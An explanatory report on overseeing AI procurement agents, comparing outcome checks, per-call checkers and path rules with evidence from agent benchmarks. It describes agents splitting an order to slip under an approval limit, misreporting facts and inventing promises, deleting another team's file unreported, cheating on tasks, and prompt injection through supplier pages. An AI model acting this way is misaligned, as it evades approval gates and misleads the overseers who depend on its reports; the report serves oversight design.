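# Governing a Procurement Agent: Final Orders, Tool Calls or the Reading of Instructions

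## What does a procurement agent do, and what in it can be governed?

Procurement is the work of buying goods and services for an organisation. It includes finding suppliers, comparing offers, agreeing terms, placing orders and matching invoices to deliveries. A procurement agent is an AI system that does some of this work from instructions in ordinary language. An employee states what the company needs, and a language model decides which catalogues to search, which suppliers to drop, whom to contact and when to order. The company pays for the result, so it has to decide whether to check the final order, the steps that led to it, or how the model interpreted the instruction.

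### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this loop as continuing until the model has finished or needs to ask a person something. By contrast, a chatbot answers and stops, and older purchasing software follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand.

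The model only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context, carries out its actions and can block them. To act, the model writes a tool call, a request to an outside function such as a search, an email or an order. The request names the function and gives the values to fill in, such as the supplier, the chair, the quantity (30) and the price (€200). The harness checks whether the agent has permission, runs the function if it does, and adds the result to the text the model receives before choosing its next action.

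Anthropic uses the word "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and counts tools and environment separately. The wider sense suits questions of oversight, because the harness is where a company can log, delay or refuse an action. However, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an agent that can write and run code could build its own email-sending function and so bypass the email tool that the company supervises. They add that most agents companies now use lack such unrestricted code execution.

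Tool calls differ in their effects. A read action fetches information and changes nothing. A write action changes a record, for example by saving a quote. A communicating action sends information to someone outside the company. Anthropic's permission settings can reflect these differences, so a user may let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. One reason to treat write and communicating actions differently is that a company can correct a wrong entry in its own database but cannot take back an email that a supplier has read. Issuing a purchase order is both a write action and a communicating one, since it creates a record in the buyer's system and reaches the supplier, who may then be entitled to payment.

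Reading carries its own risks. A supplier's web page can contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted to divert any agent that processes the page. Emails the agent sends later can also repeat anything it has read.

### How companies use procurement agents

Most of the evidence on present use comes from firms that sell advice, software or news to the trade. Much of it suggests that agents search, sort and draft, while people still decide whether to buy. *Scaling agentic AI in tech procurement*, by the consultancy BCG, reports on a 2026 survey of more than 200 technology and procurement leaders. It covers six uses, none of which ends in an order: vendor discovery, drafting requests for proposals, contract analysis, spending analysis, risk monitoring and supplier performance. At a clear majority of the companies, either the agent only makes recommendations or a person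 approves its significant decisions before they take effect. Asked about obstacles, 71 percent named trust in autonomous decisions and 48 percent named the difficulty of auditing them. Romano (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, an analysis for the market research firm IBISWorld, similarly describes agents that extract contract terms and route low-risk requests, while procurement staff choose the supplier and handle high-value exceptions.

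*Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports even stricter limits. It draws on a survey of 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesaler, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms in the survey limit agents to looking things up. Only 5 percent of the retailers let an agent carry out actions, and they require human approval. The sample is so small that this 5 percent is perhaps one company, and the survey covered agents in general, not just those used for purchasing.

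Some large buyers have gone much further. Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum for "tail-spend" contracts, the many small contracts it has with thousands of suppliers, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) also names Maersk and Vodafone, and describes the terms the agents negotiate as binding. Such agents seldom work without supervision. In production, they work alongside rule-based approval layers, databases for verifying costs, escalation procedures and human sign-off, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

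In November 2026 Amazon extended the option to ordinary business customers, for software. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a company can now give an agent a budget, set which purchases go to a person, and let the agent buy some categories of product alone. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that he expects agents to take over small, frequent purchases and people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and above. If he is right, office furniture for one floor of a building will be among the earlier purchases that companies hand over to agents.

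Few large organisations have fully defined when AI may act alone in procurement and when a person must approve. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In March and April 2026, only 18 percent had done so, the lowest figure among the seven organisational changes in the survey. Gartner advises companies on such changes and so has an interest in finding a gap, but no other survey mentioned above put the question of AI's authority so directly to people who run purchasing.

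### An order for 60 chairs

Suppose a manager writes to the company's procurement agent: "Order 60 decent desk chairs, about €200 each, from a reliable supplier, as soon as possible." The company's rules require a manager's approval for any purchase above €10,000. The message does not count as approval, because approval means agreeing to a particular supplier and price. The rules also require three quotes and the vetting of new suppliers, and they forbid telling a supplier the budget. The company applies the approval rule by setting the harness to hold every order above €10,000 until a manager releases it.

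One run of the agent takes 30 tool calls.

| Calls | What the agent does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opens the purchasing rules, the delivery address and the register of known suppliers | Read |
| 4–11 | Searches catalogues, finds 40 suppliers and filters them down to 5 | Read |
| 12–16 | Opens the offers of the 5 | Read |
| 17 | Saves the shortlist | Write |
| 18–20 | Emails 3 of the suppliers to ask for a quote | Communicate |
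| 21–23 | Opens the 3 replies | Read |
| 24–26 | Files the 3 quotes | Write |
| 27 | Looks up the registration and credit record of the supplier it prefers, which is new to the company | Read |
| 28 | Records the result of this vetting in the register | Write |
| 29 | Orders 30 chairs for €6,000 | Write and communicate |
| 30 | Orders another 30 chairs for €6,000 from the same supplier | Write and communicate |

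The search in calls 4 to 16 resembles the one in *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, modelled on real business-to-business trading platforms. Agents first select products, then narrow the offers by constraints such as minimum order quantity, availability and delivery speed. The simulation supplies these attributes without a ranking, so each agent has to construct its own.

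In the chair run, the agent's ranking depends on the word "reliable", which it reads as "at least 500 online reviews". That criterion removes 35 of the 40 suppliers. The 35 could include a manufacturer that has delivered to offices on time for decades but has hardly any online reviews because consumers never buy from it.

The last two calls bring the total to €12,000. Each order is €4,000 under the limit, so the harness lets both through. The calls don't show why the agent split the purchase. It may have been avoiding the delay of an approval because the manager asked for speed, or the supplier may have had 30 chairs in stock and 30 on the way. Either way, the purchase goes through without approval.

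### Four levels of checking

Before the agent searches, it needs an interpretation, meaning the specific goal, facts and limits that it reads into the instruction. "Decent", "about", "reliable" and "as soon as possible" can each be read in more than one way. Someone who checks the interpretation asks whether 500 reviews are a fair test of reliability, or whether "about €200" would allow €215. The log can contain little evidence of the interpretation. In the chair run, the only sign of how the agent understood "reliable" may be one number in a search filter.

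A step check examines a single tool call, before or after the harness carries it out. Some violations occur entirely within one call. For example, if the email in call 18 mentioned the €200, it would break the secrecy rule, and a checker could detect that using only the email and the rule.

The path is the full sequence of an agent's steps and their results in one run. Kaptein and colleagues, who centre their account on the path, record each step's type of action, input and output. They look at the sequence partly because the model decides at each step what to do next, so the same agent can take a different path when given the same task again. They also note that later steps use the results of earlier ones, so whether a step is acceptable can depend on what came before. In their example, an agent reads a database and then emails an outsider. Each step is innocuous alone, but together they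 may be a leak. Timing also matters for vetting in the chair run, where the lookup in call 27 is useful because it precedes the order, and the same lookup after call 30 would be too late.

Kaptein and colleagues put this in the form of a function that the harness, or a separate system beside it, would evaluate before each action:

probability of a violation = *f*(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

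A path rule uses the second term, while an ordinary access permission does not. An agent with ordinary permissions to read the database and send email can do both at any time and in any order. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so the formula defines a path rule but doesn't show that companies can write good ones.

Finally, an outcome check compares the final order, the final records or the agent's closing report with what the buyer wanted, without examining the steps the agent took. For the chairs, this means checking that the order is for 60 chairs at €200 each, with a delivery date that suits the office.

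### Before the act and after it

At each of these levels, a company can intervene before the agent acts or examine what it did afterwards. The most common ways to intervene beforehand are permissions and approval gates. Permissions determine which calls the harness will carry out; in Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An approval gate holds an action until a person or a rule allows it. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe such gates in a trial system they built with a large supermarket chain. The agents draft purchase orders and justify the choice of supplier, and a manager must approve each order before it goes out.

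Approval can also come earlier. In the Plan Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent acts on it. If a plan for the chairs included the line "keep suppliers with at least 500 reviews", the manager could strike it out before the search began. Instructions such as "never divide an order" also take effect beforehand, but Kaptein and colleagues observe that they make a violation less likely and cannot prevent one.

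An auditor reads the log after the run, compares it with the rules and can then cancel an order, correct an entry or tighten a permission. *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement* (Lagonsin, 2026) relays the vendor's description of a system that marks each action as automated or human for later audit and lets a company switch the agent's actions on or off at individual steps of the process. Unlike any gate, an auditor can read the complete run. When the harness passes call 29, the second order does not yet exist. However, by the time of the audit, the supplier may have shipped the chairs.

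Controls of some kind are common, at least among agents that run on Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and used Claude to classify them. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

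These proportions don't apply well to purchasing. Nearly half of the calls were software work, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, whereas 5 of the 30 calls in the chair run reach a supplier. Anthropic's researchers also had to examine each call separately and could not join calls into paths. If calls 29 and 30 had been in their sample, they would have appeared as unrelated purchases by an agent with an approval rule in place.

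Each of the two orders looks correct on its own. Each is for suitable chairs at the right price, from a vetted supplier, after three quotes and below the limit. Together they make a €12,000 purchase that no manager approved, which buyers call order splitting. Both also relied on a test of reliability that nobody at the company chose. At which level would someone notice either problem?

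## What does a check of the final order catch and miss?

An outcome check of the chair purchase would cover most of what the manager asked for, but it would pass the split order unless its author thought to add the two halves together.

### Three kinds of outcome check

After the run, a company can use software to check whether the purchasing database contains the expected orders: 60 chairs, at an acceptable price, for delivery to the right address. Developers test agents in much the same way. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, compares the database at the end of a run with the state that the task's author set in advance.

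A person or a language model can also judge from the agent's closing report whether it did the job. This requires no access to the database, but the reader has to rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing agents, distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. A procurement agent could report an order for 60 chairs even though the harness had refused half of it.

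Purchasing departments also use the three-way match, a check much older than AI agents. A clerk or a program compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice, and releases payment only if quantities and prices agree. The warehouse writes one of these documents and the supplier another, so the check doesn't rely on the agent alone. But it compares the other two documents against the order, so it can miss a mistake in the order itself. If the agent orders 60 bar stools by mistake and the supplier delivers and bills for 60, all three documents agree.

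The three checks would detect different problems in the chair purchase:

| What went wrong | Comparing final records | Reading the agent's report | Three-way match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered at €250 a chair | Detected | Detected if the report gives the price | Missed, since the invoice agrees with the order |
| The supplier delivered 58 chairs | Missed, since delivery comes later | Missed | Detected |
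| The agent told a supplier the budget | Missed | Detected only if the agent mentions it | Missed |
| The agent vetted the supplier after ordering | Detected only if the check compares dates | Detected only if the agent mentions it | Missed |
| The agent placed two €6,000 orders without approval | Detected only if the check adds them up | Detected only if the agent mentions both | Missed |
| The agent required 500 online reviews | Missed | Detected only if the agent mentions it | Missed |

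### The case for judging the result

Outcome checks take little work. A few lines of code, run once per purchase, can compare an order with a quantity, a price limit and an address, whereas someone who checks the steps of the chair run has to examine 30 calls. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of checks written in code.

Checking the final order also tests whether the agent ordered what the buyer wants. The company is buying chairs so that 60 people can sit at their desks, and its procedures exist to serve that goal. An agent could collect three quotes, vet the supplier, wait for approval and then order a chair too low for the desks. Checking the order against the desk height would catch this mistake, even though the agent followed the procedure.

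A third argument is that many routes lead to a good order. The agent in the chair run searched catalogues and contacted three suppliers. Another agent might start from the company's register, find valid quotes from three known suppliers, and finish in 12 calls. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls are "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. They advise that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

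That advice concerns tests before release, where a failed run harms nobody. In a live purchase, a supplier may already have read an email that the agent should not have sent. The same guide does not recommend outcome checks alone. It objects to prescribing the whole sequence of steps, but a test can still require a few particular ones. Its example test for a refund agent requires both a refund in the database and a tool call that verifies the customer's identity. The guide also tells developers to read full transcripts regularly, and it compares evaluation methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover.

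Outcome checks can also be too rigid, because someone has to define the correct result in advance. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test and reached a better solution for the customer, but the test scored this as a failure. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, the same model's score rose from 42 to 95 percent after researchers corrected the grading and switched to a less restrictive harness. The original grader had, for example, rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…".

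A purchase seldom has an answer key. Anthropic's criterion for a good test is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two buyers would agree on whether the agent had ordered 60 chairs, but they might disagree about whether the chairs are decent or the supplier reliable. The guide describes research tasks as similarly hard to grade, because what counts as thorough or well sourced depends on what the research is for. Finding a reliable supplier is more like research than like booking a specified flight. An automatic check of the chair order can therefore cover quantity, price, address, date and total, but the choice of supplier still needs someone's judgement.

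### Correct results after broken procedures

A false pass is a run that reaches the correct outcome but breaks a required procedure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how common false passes are on τ-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, with another model playing the customer. τ-bench's own check decided which runs succeeded.

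GPT-5 then served as a judge. It read the company's policy, the expected answer and the transcript of each run, and gave a verdict on six points: whether the agent's actions complied with the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, whether it reported data correctly, whether it respected the customer's wishes, and whether it answered the customer's questions. Cao and colleagues combined these verdicts by multiplication:

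success without a violation = success × *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*₆

Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure turns a success into a false pass.

| Model | Shop: success | Shop: success without a violation | Airline: success | Airline: success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

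Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes were false passes, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop, Mistral's model beat Kimi when only outcomes counted but fell behind when procedure counted too, so a company choosing by outcome would have picked the model that broke more rules. Consistency fell further when procedure counted. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24 percent.

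In one of the airline runs, a customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her status as regular, but then handed the case to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. τ-bench counted the run as a success because the database was correctly left unchanged. Similarly, a purchasing agent could find no vetting record for a supplier and still tell the manager that the supplier is approved. In another run, Kimi made the right flight change but told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m.

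Hand checks by Cao and colleagues reduce the concern about using a model as judge in this study. They checked 150 of the judge's findings and upheld 134. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as false passes and confirmed 124. This second check covers only runs the judge had flagged, so it shows that most of the flagged violations were real but not how many the judge missed.

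The all-or-nothing scoring matters more. An agent with a 95 percent chance of passing each of six independent points would fail at least one in 26 percent of runs, which is close to GPT-5's rate of false passes. The points also differ greatly in importance. In the airline runs, breaches of policy in the agent's actions and decisions made up 24 to 35 percent of the errors, depending on the model. Most of the rest were false statements or unkept promises. A purchasing manager would care much more about a false statement that a supplier had passed vetting than about a supplier's unanswered question. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring ignores severity and suggest weighting violations by risk.

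Their reading also revealed errors in τ-bench's outcome check. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow it. GPT-5 refused and offered her a new booking. She agreed, but the simulation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. τ-bench counted this as a success because the database had not changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the check would have counted the run as a failure.

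### The same gap under explicit rules

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against more explicit requirements, most of them derived from US regulations. Its 120 customer-service tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one banking task, a customer reports a wrong amount by phone to a bank that wants such reports confirmed in writing. The bank must tell the customer so and give the address. An agent can file the same dispute with or without giving this notice, and the dispute record doesn't show whether it did.

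Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.3 percent) reached the correct outcome, but only 116 (13.8 percent) also met every process requirement. The other 466 were false passes, which made up 80 percent of the runs that an outcome check would have accepted. The gap was widest in banking, where 94 percent of runs reached the correct outcome but only 6 percent also met every process requirement. Two models, glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash, each reached the correct outcome in 77.5 percent of their runs, but glm-5.1 also met every process requirement in 21.7 percent of its runs, compared with 13.3 percent for deepseek-v4-flash.

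Much of this result depends on a language model's reading of the transcripts. Yu and colleagues used coded rules to check matters such as the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check requirements that depend on wording. A run passed only if both accepted it. The model alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, the coded rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Someone who trusted only the coded rules would still count 137 false passes, or 24 percent of the correct outcomes, though that is far below 80 percent.

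The model judge does not appear to have been too strict. A software engineer who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of its 87 fail verdicts and would have failed 10 of the 33 runs it passed. These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy, because the same 120 runs were also used to refine its instructions. Replacing it with a newer model on 720 of the runs raised the share that passed on both counts only from 13.9 to 14.7 percent.

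As in the τ-bench study, a single failed item, however minor, fails the whole run, and some items are not required by law. In 47 of the false passes, the agent broke a rule that it must read an insurance policy's summary before checking whether the caller may report a claim. Yu and colleagues took that sequence from an insurer's workflow, and no regulation prescribes it. The age of the models matters less. False passes would still make up 78 percent of the correct outcomes without gpt-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest of the seven models.

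These rates are weak evidence of how often a procurement agent would break a rule, because many of the requirements are notices that a firm owes to consumers, and the chair company has only a handful of purchasing rules. But the reason for the gap also applies to procurement. A final record contains no evidence of a notice or a check that should have come before it, unless the procedure leaves a record of its own. The chair company requires such records for quotes and vetting, so an outcome check could at least confirm that three quotes and a vetting result are on file. It has no such record for the rule against telling suppliers the budget.

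### Who may submit the final action

CXBENCH also compares two ways to handle the last step. In the normal setting, the agent can only prepare a draft. The customer confirms the important fields, and the harness submits the draft if those fields still match. A company might put the same kind of approval gate in front of a purchase order. In the alternative setting, the agent has the submission tool and is responsible for asking the customer first.

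On the same 120 tasks, 20.8 percent of GPT-5.4's runs passed on both outcome and process when the harness submitted the draft, against 0.8 percent when the agent submitted it. Most of this gap came from a scoring rule that banned the agent from submitting. Almost every successful run in the second setting broke that rule by using the tool it had been given. When Yu and colleagues scored the runs again without the checks specific to submission, the figures were 20.8 and 18.3 percent, a difference well within chance.

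An intermediate result suggests that the gate still had some effect. When Yu and colleagues removed only the ban on submission by the agent, 9 of the 120 runs passed, compared with 22 when they removed every submission check. The 13 runs that made up the difference failed only the other submission checks. These include whether the customer confirmed before submission and whether the agent submitted what the customer had confirmed, both of which a gate guarantees. The gate evidently did not make the agent more careful about notices, promises or earlier checks, since the agent did about equally well on those with or without it. Likewise, having a manager release the chair order would ensure approval of a particular supplier and price, but it would not affect an email that had already revealed the budget.

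### Judging an agent by its report

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a language model reading the agent's closing reports can flag a large share of the bad runs even if it cannot tell them from good ones.

Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure. A fixed script handles every request correctly. A program creates each faulty run by making one change to a correct run at a known step and then replaying it, so the faulty run differs from its "clean parent" only in the fault and its consequences. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

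Two judges used the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge received the request and the agent's final reply to the customer. The full-log judge received every step, with instructions to check each one against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Final record still correct? | Reply changed? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Its paired discrimination | Flagged by full-log judge |
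|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the refund policy | Yes | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Yes | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | In half the cases | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops too early | No | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |
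| No fault (clean runs) | Yes | – | 33% | – | 0% |

Paired discrimination compares each fault with its clean parent:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every fault and no clean parents, and 0 if it flags faults and clean parents equally often, even if it catches every fault.

When a refund was issued without an eligibility check, the reply was identical to the clean parent's, so the reply-only judge received the same text in both cases and gave the same verdict. It flagged 74 percent of these refunds because that was the rate at which it distrusted correct replies of that sort. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct refusals in cases where the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. A better model could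 not have detected the skipped checks more reliably from the same text, because the text contained no information about them.

Two further results show that the flagging rate is misleading on its own. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's rates on the first four types of fault fell to between 20 and 26 percent, and paired discrimination stayed at zero. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which had the full log and the same instructions to check each step, caught 99 percent of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its flags were useless for telling faulty runs from sound ones.

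Comparing the final records would have worked better here than reading the reply. It would have caught all 125 faults that led to a wrong result, including refunds where the reply gave the correct amount but the payment didn't match. It would have missed all 175 faults that left the final record correct. The full-log judge caught most of those, but it flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises. In one case, the agent claimed in its reply to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge checked each step in the log, found nothing wrong and passed the run. A company that has a model read the full log of a purchase would still need to compare the agent's report with that log.

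### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test set were faulty, a rate no company would tolerate. Mohammadi therefore also calculated precision, the share of flagged runs that are faulty, assuming a fault rate of 5 percent.

In 1,000 such runs, 50 are faulty and 950 are clean. The reply-only judge flags 61 percent of faulty runs overall, which makes 31, and 33 percent of clean ones, which makes 314. A reviewer would have to open 345 runs to find 31 faults, a precision of 9 percent. Opening runs at random would give 5 percent. In general, with *p* for the share of faulty runs, *r* for the share of those that the judge flags and *f* for the share of clean runs that it flags:

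precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The full-log judge flags 86 percent of the faulty runs, or 43 of the 50. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs in the test, so at the observed rates its precision is 100 percent. But that result is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. At 3.6 percent, the judge would flag 34 of the 950 clean runs, and its precision would be 55 percent. Mohammadi concludes that 100 clean runs are too few to certify the judge for live use. The full-log judge also took 10.4 seconds per run, against 3.5 for the reply-only judge.

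These tests used a small model from 2024, a single support desk, and exactly one fault in each faulty run. A stronger judge would probably raise fewer false alarms, but the zeros in the table would remain because they result from what the judge can read.

### Cheating by current models

How rare faults are depends on the agent's model, and the newest models vary widely. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span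 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

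Faisal describes a scenario close to a purchasing problem. An agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Someone who checked only the free space would have seen a success. Testers usually find such behaviour by reading the steps the agent took. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, detects cheating in its own tests with a language model that reads the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

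Gray Swan counts cheating, which is much narrower than breaking a procedure, so the low rates of the best models are not evidence that false passes have become rare. An agent that forgets a required notice, or files two quotes when the rules require three, has not necessarily cheated. Even a model that never cheats could break the purchasing rules if they are missing from its context or open to more than one reading.

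Rarer faults also lower the precision of imperfect checks. If 0.8 percent of runs were faulty and Mohammadi's reply-only judge performed as before, its precision would fall from 9 to 1.5 percent, and reviewers would open about 68 runs for each fault they found. If the full-log judge's false-alarm rate were at the upper end of its possible range, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. When faults are this rare, comparing records in code becomes relatively more attractive because it can run on every order with hardly any false alarms, although it detects only what the records contain.

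### Faults that an agent makes on its own

Planted faults don't show which faults agents tend to make, so Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 handle 60 refund requests itself. Eight coded rules and a check of the outcome found problems in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. This fault often shows in the reply. A judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, while one that read the full log flagged 6. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed, against 4 for the full-log judge. So if an agent usually fails by leaving the job unfinished, reading only its reply can catch more of the failures than reading the full log, but with many false alarms. These numbers are only a rough indication, because the same model drove the agent and judged it, and the coded rules could not detect two of the six types of fault.

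The 47 passed runs also test Anthropic's warning about fixed sequences. The eight rules had missed all 50 planted runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the exact order of steps in the correct script. It caught all 50 and flagged none of the clean runs, as expected, since the same script had produced the clean runs. In the agent's own work, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main checker had passed.

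Some of those 27 flags were justified and others were not. In 25 of the runs, the agent had passed the case to a human colleague more than once, and in 2 it had looked up the customer twice, which wastes a little time. But in 17 of the 27 runs, the agent had passed the case on without checking eligibility, a step in the written procedure. A looser rule that required the procedure's calls in order but allowed extra calls in between still flagged these 17 runs but not the other 10. For the chairs, a rule that prescribed all 30 calls would reject an agent that used valid quotes from known suppliers. A rule that vetting must come before the order would let that agent through and stop one that vetted too late.

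## What does checking each tool call add and cost?

A supplier may learn the company's budget before anyone reads the final order. Checking each tool call can hold the email that would reveal it. However, each check adds a short delay, and some checks raise false alarms.

### From proposed call to verdict

The agent writes a call, such as an email to a supplier, and the harness intercepts it before anything leaves the company. The harness gives a checker the name of the tool, the arguments (here, the recipient and the text) and the identities of the agent and the employee it works for. The checker needs the identities because a company may let one agent draft orders and only another submit them. Depending on the checker's verdict, the harness carries out the call, blocks it, changes it or sends it to a person. For example, the harness could delete the sentence that mentions €200 from the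 email in call 18.

Checkers differ in what else they receive. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model as a checker and gave it the user's request and the history of the run, so it could also apply rules that depend on earlier steps. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad action, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain planted text. When Anthropic's engineers included both, the checker became worse at catching actions that the user had not authorised. Without them, however, the checker can't trace where a value came from. If a purchasing agent placed an order with supplier number 4471, such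 a checker could not tell whether the number came from the register or the agent had invented it.

### A search, an email and an order

The checker can be a fixed rule, a language model or a person. Each would handle the calls in the chair run differently:

| Call | Fixed rule | Reviewing model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for suppliers with at least 500 reviews | Allows it, because the agent may search freely | May question the filter if its instructions cover such choices | May object to the filter, but would have to read every search |
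| Email that mentions the €200 budget | Blocks it if the text contains "200" | Can also recognise "two hundred euros" | Recognises it after a careful reading |
| Order for 30 chairs at €6,000 | Allows it, because the total is below €10,000 | May notice that the manager asked for 60 | May notice the same, and has the authority to approve the purchase |

A fixed rule takes almost no time and always gives the same verdict on the same call. It works well for conditions that software can compute, such as a price limit, but poorly for language. A rule against "200", for example, would also stop an email asking whether the chairs can carry 200 kilograms. A model handles wording better, but it can block acceptable calls or allow bad ones, and it may judge the same email differently on another day. A person is the slowest of the three, but the company's approval rule exists partly so that a particular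 manager answers for the spending, and neither software nor a model can take over that responsibility.

### Reviews assigned at random

Ordinary logs make it hard to tell whether reviews improve an agent's work, because companies tend to review calls that look risky, and runs with risky calls may fail more often anyway. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solved this problem by choosing at random which calls to review. The harness held each tool call an agent proposed, then either carried it out or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability.

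Their first experiment used the simulated shop from τ-bench, where two agents each attempted 228 tasks ten times. One agent ran on GPT-5 nano, the other on Claude Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer on GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer received the shop's policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the proposed call, but could not look anything up itself. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

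Because chance alone decided which calls went to review, the difference in final success measures what the review achieved:

effect of a review = success rate after reviewed calls − success rate after unreviewed calls

Later calls in both groups still had an even chance of review, so the result is the effect of one additional review, not of reviewing every call.

For GPT-5 nano, reviews of both read and write calls raised the success rate. Reviewing customer lookups, order lookups, cancellations and item changes all helped, while the results for catalogue searches and payment changes were too uncertain to show an effect. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls made almost no difference on average, although reviewing account-detail lookups helped. Sawarni and colleagues also tried nine policies on GPT-5 nano that each reviewed only one kind of call, and estimated that all nine did better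 than no review.

Reviewing a narrow set of calls can help more than reviewing a broad one. In a second experiment, the agents operated a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised the model's score by 1.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the calls that turned a date into a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A purchasing agent does similar work when it converts "three weeks from Monday" into a delivery date.

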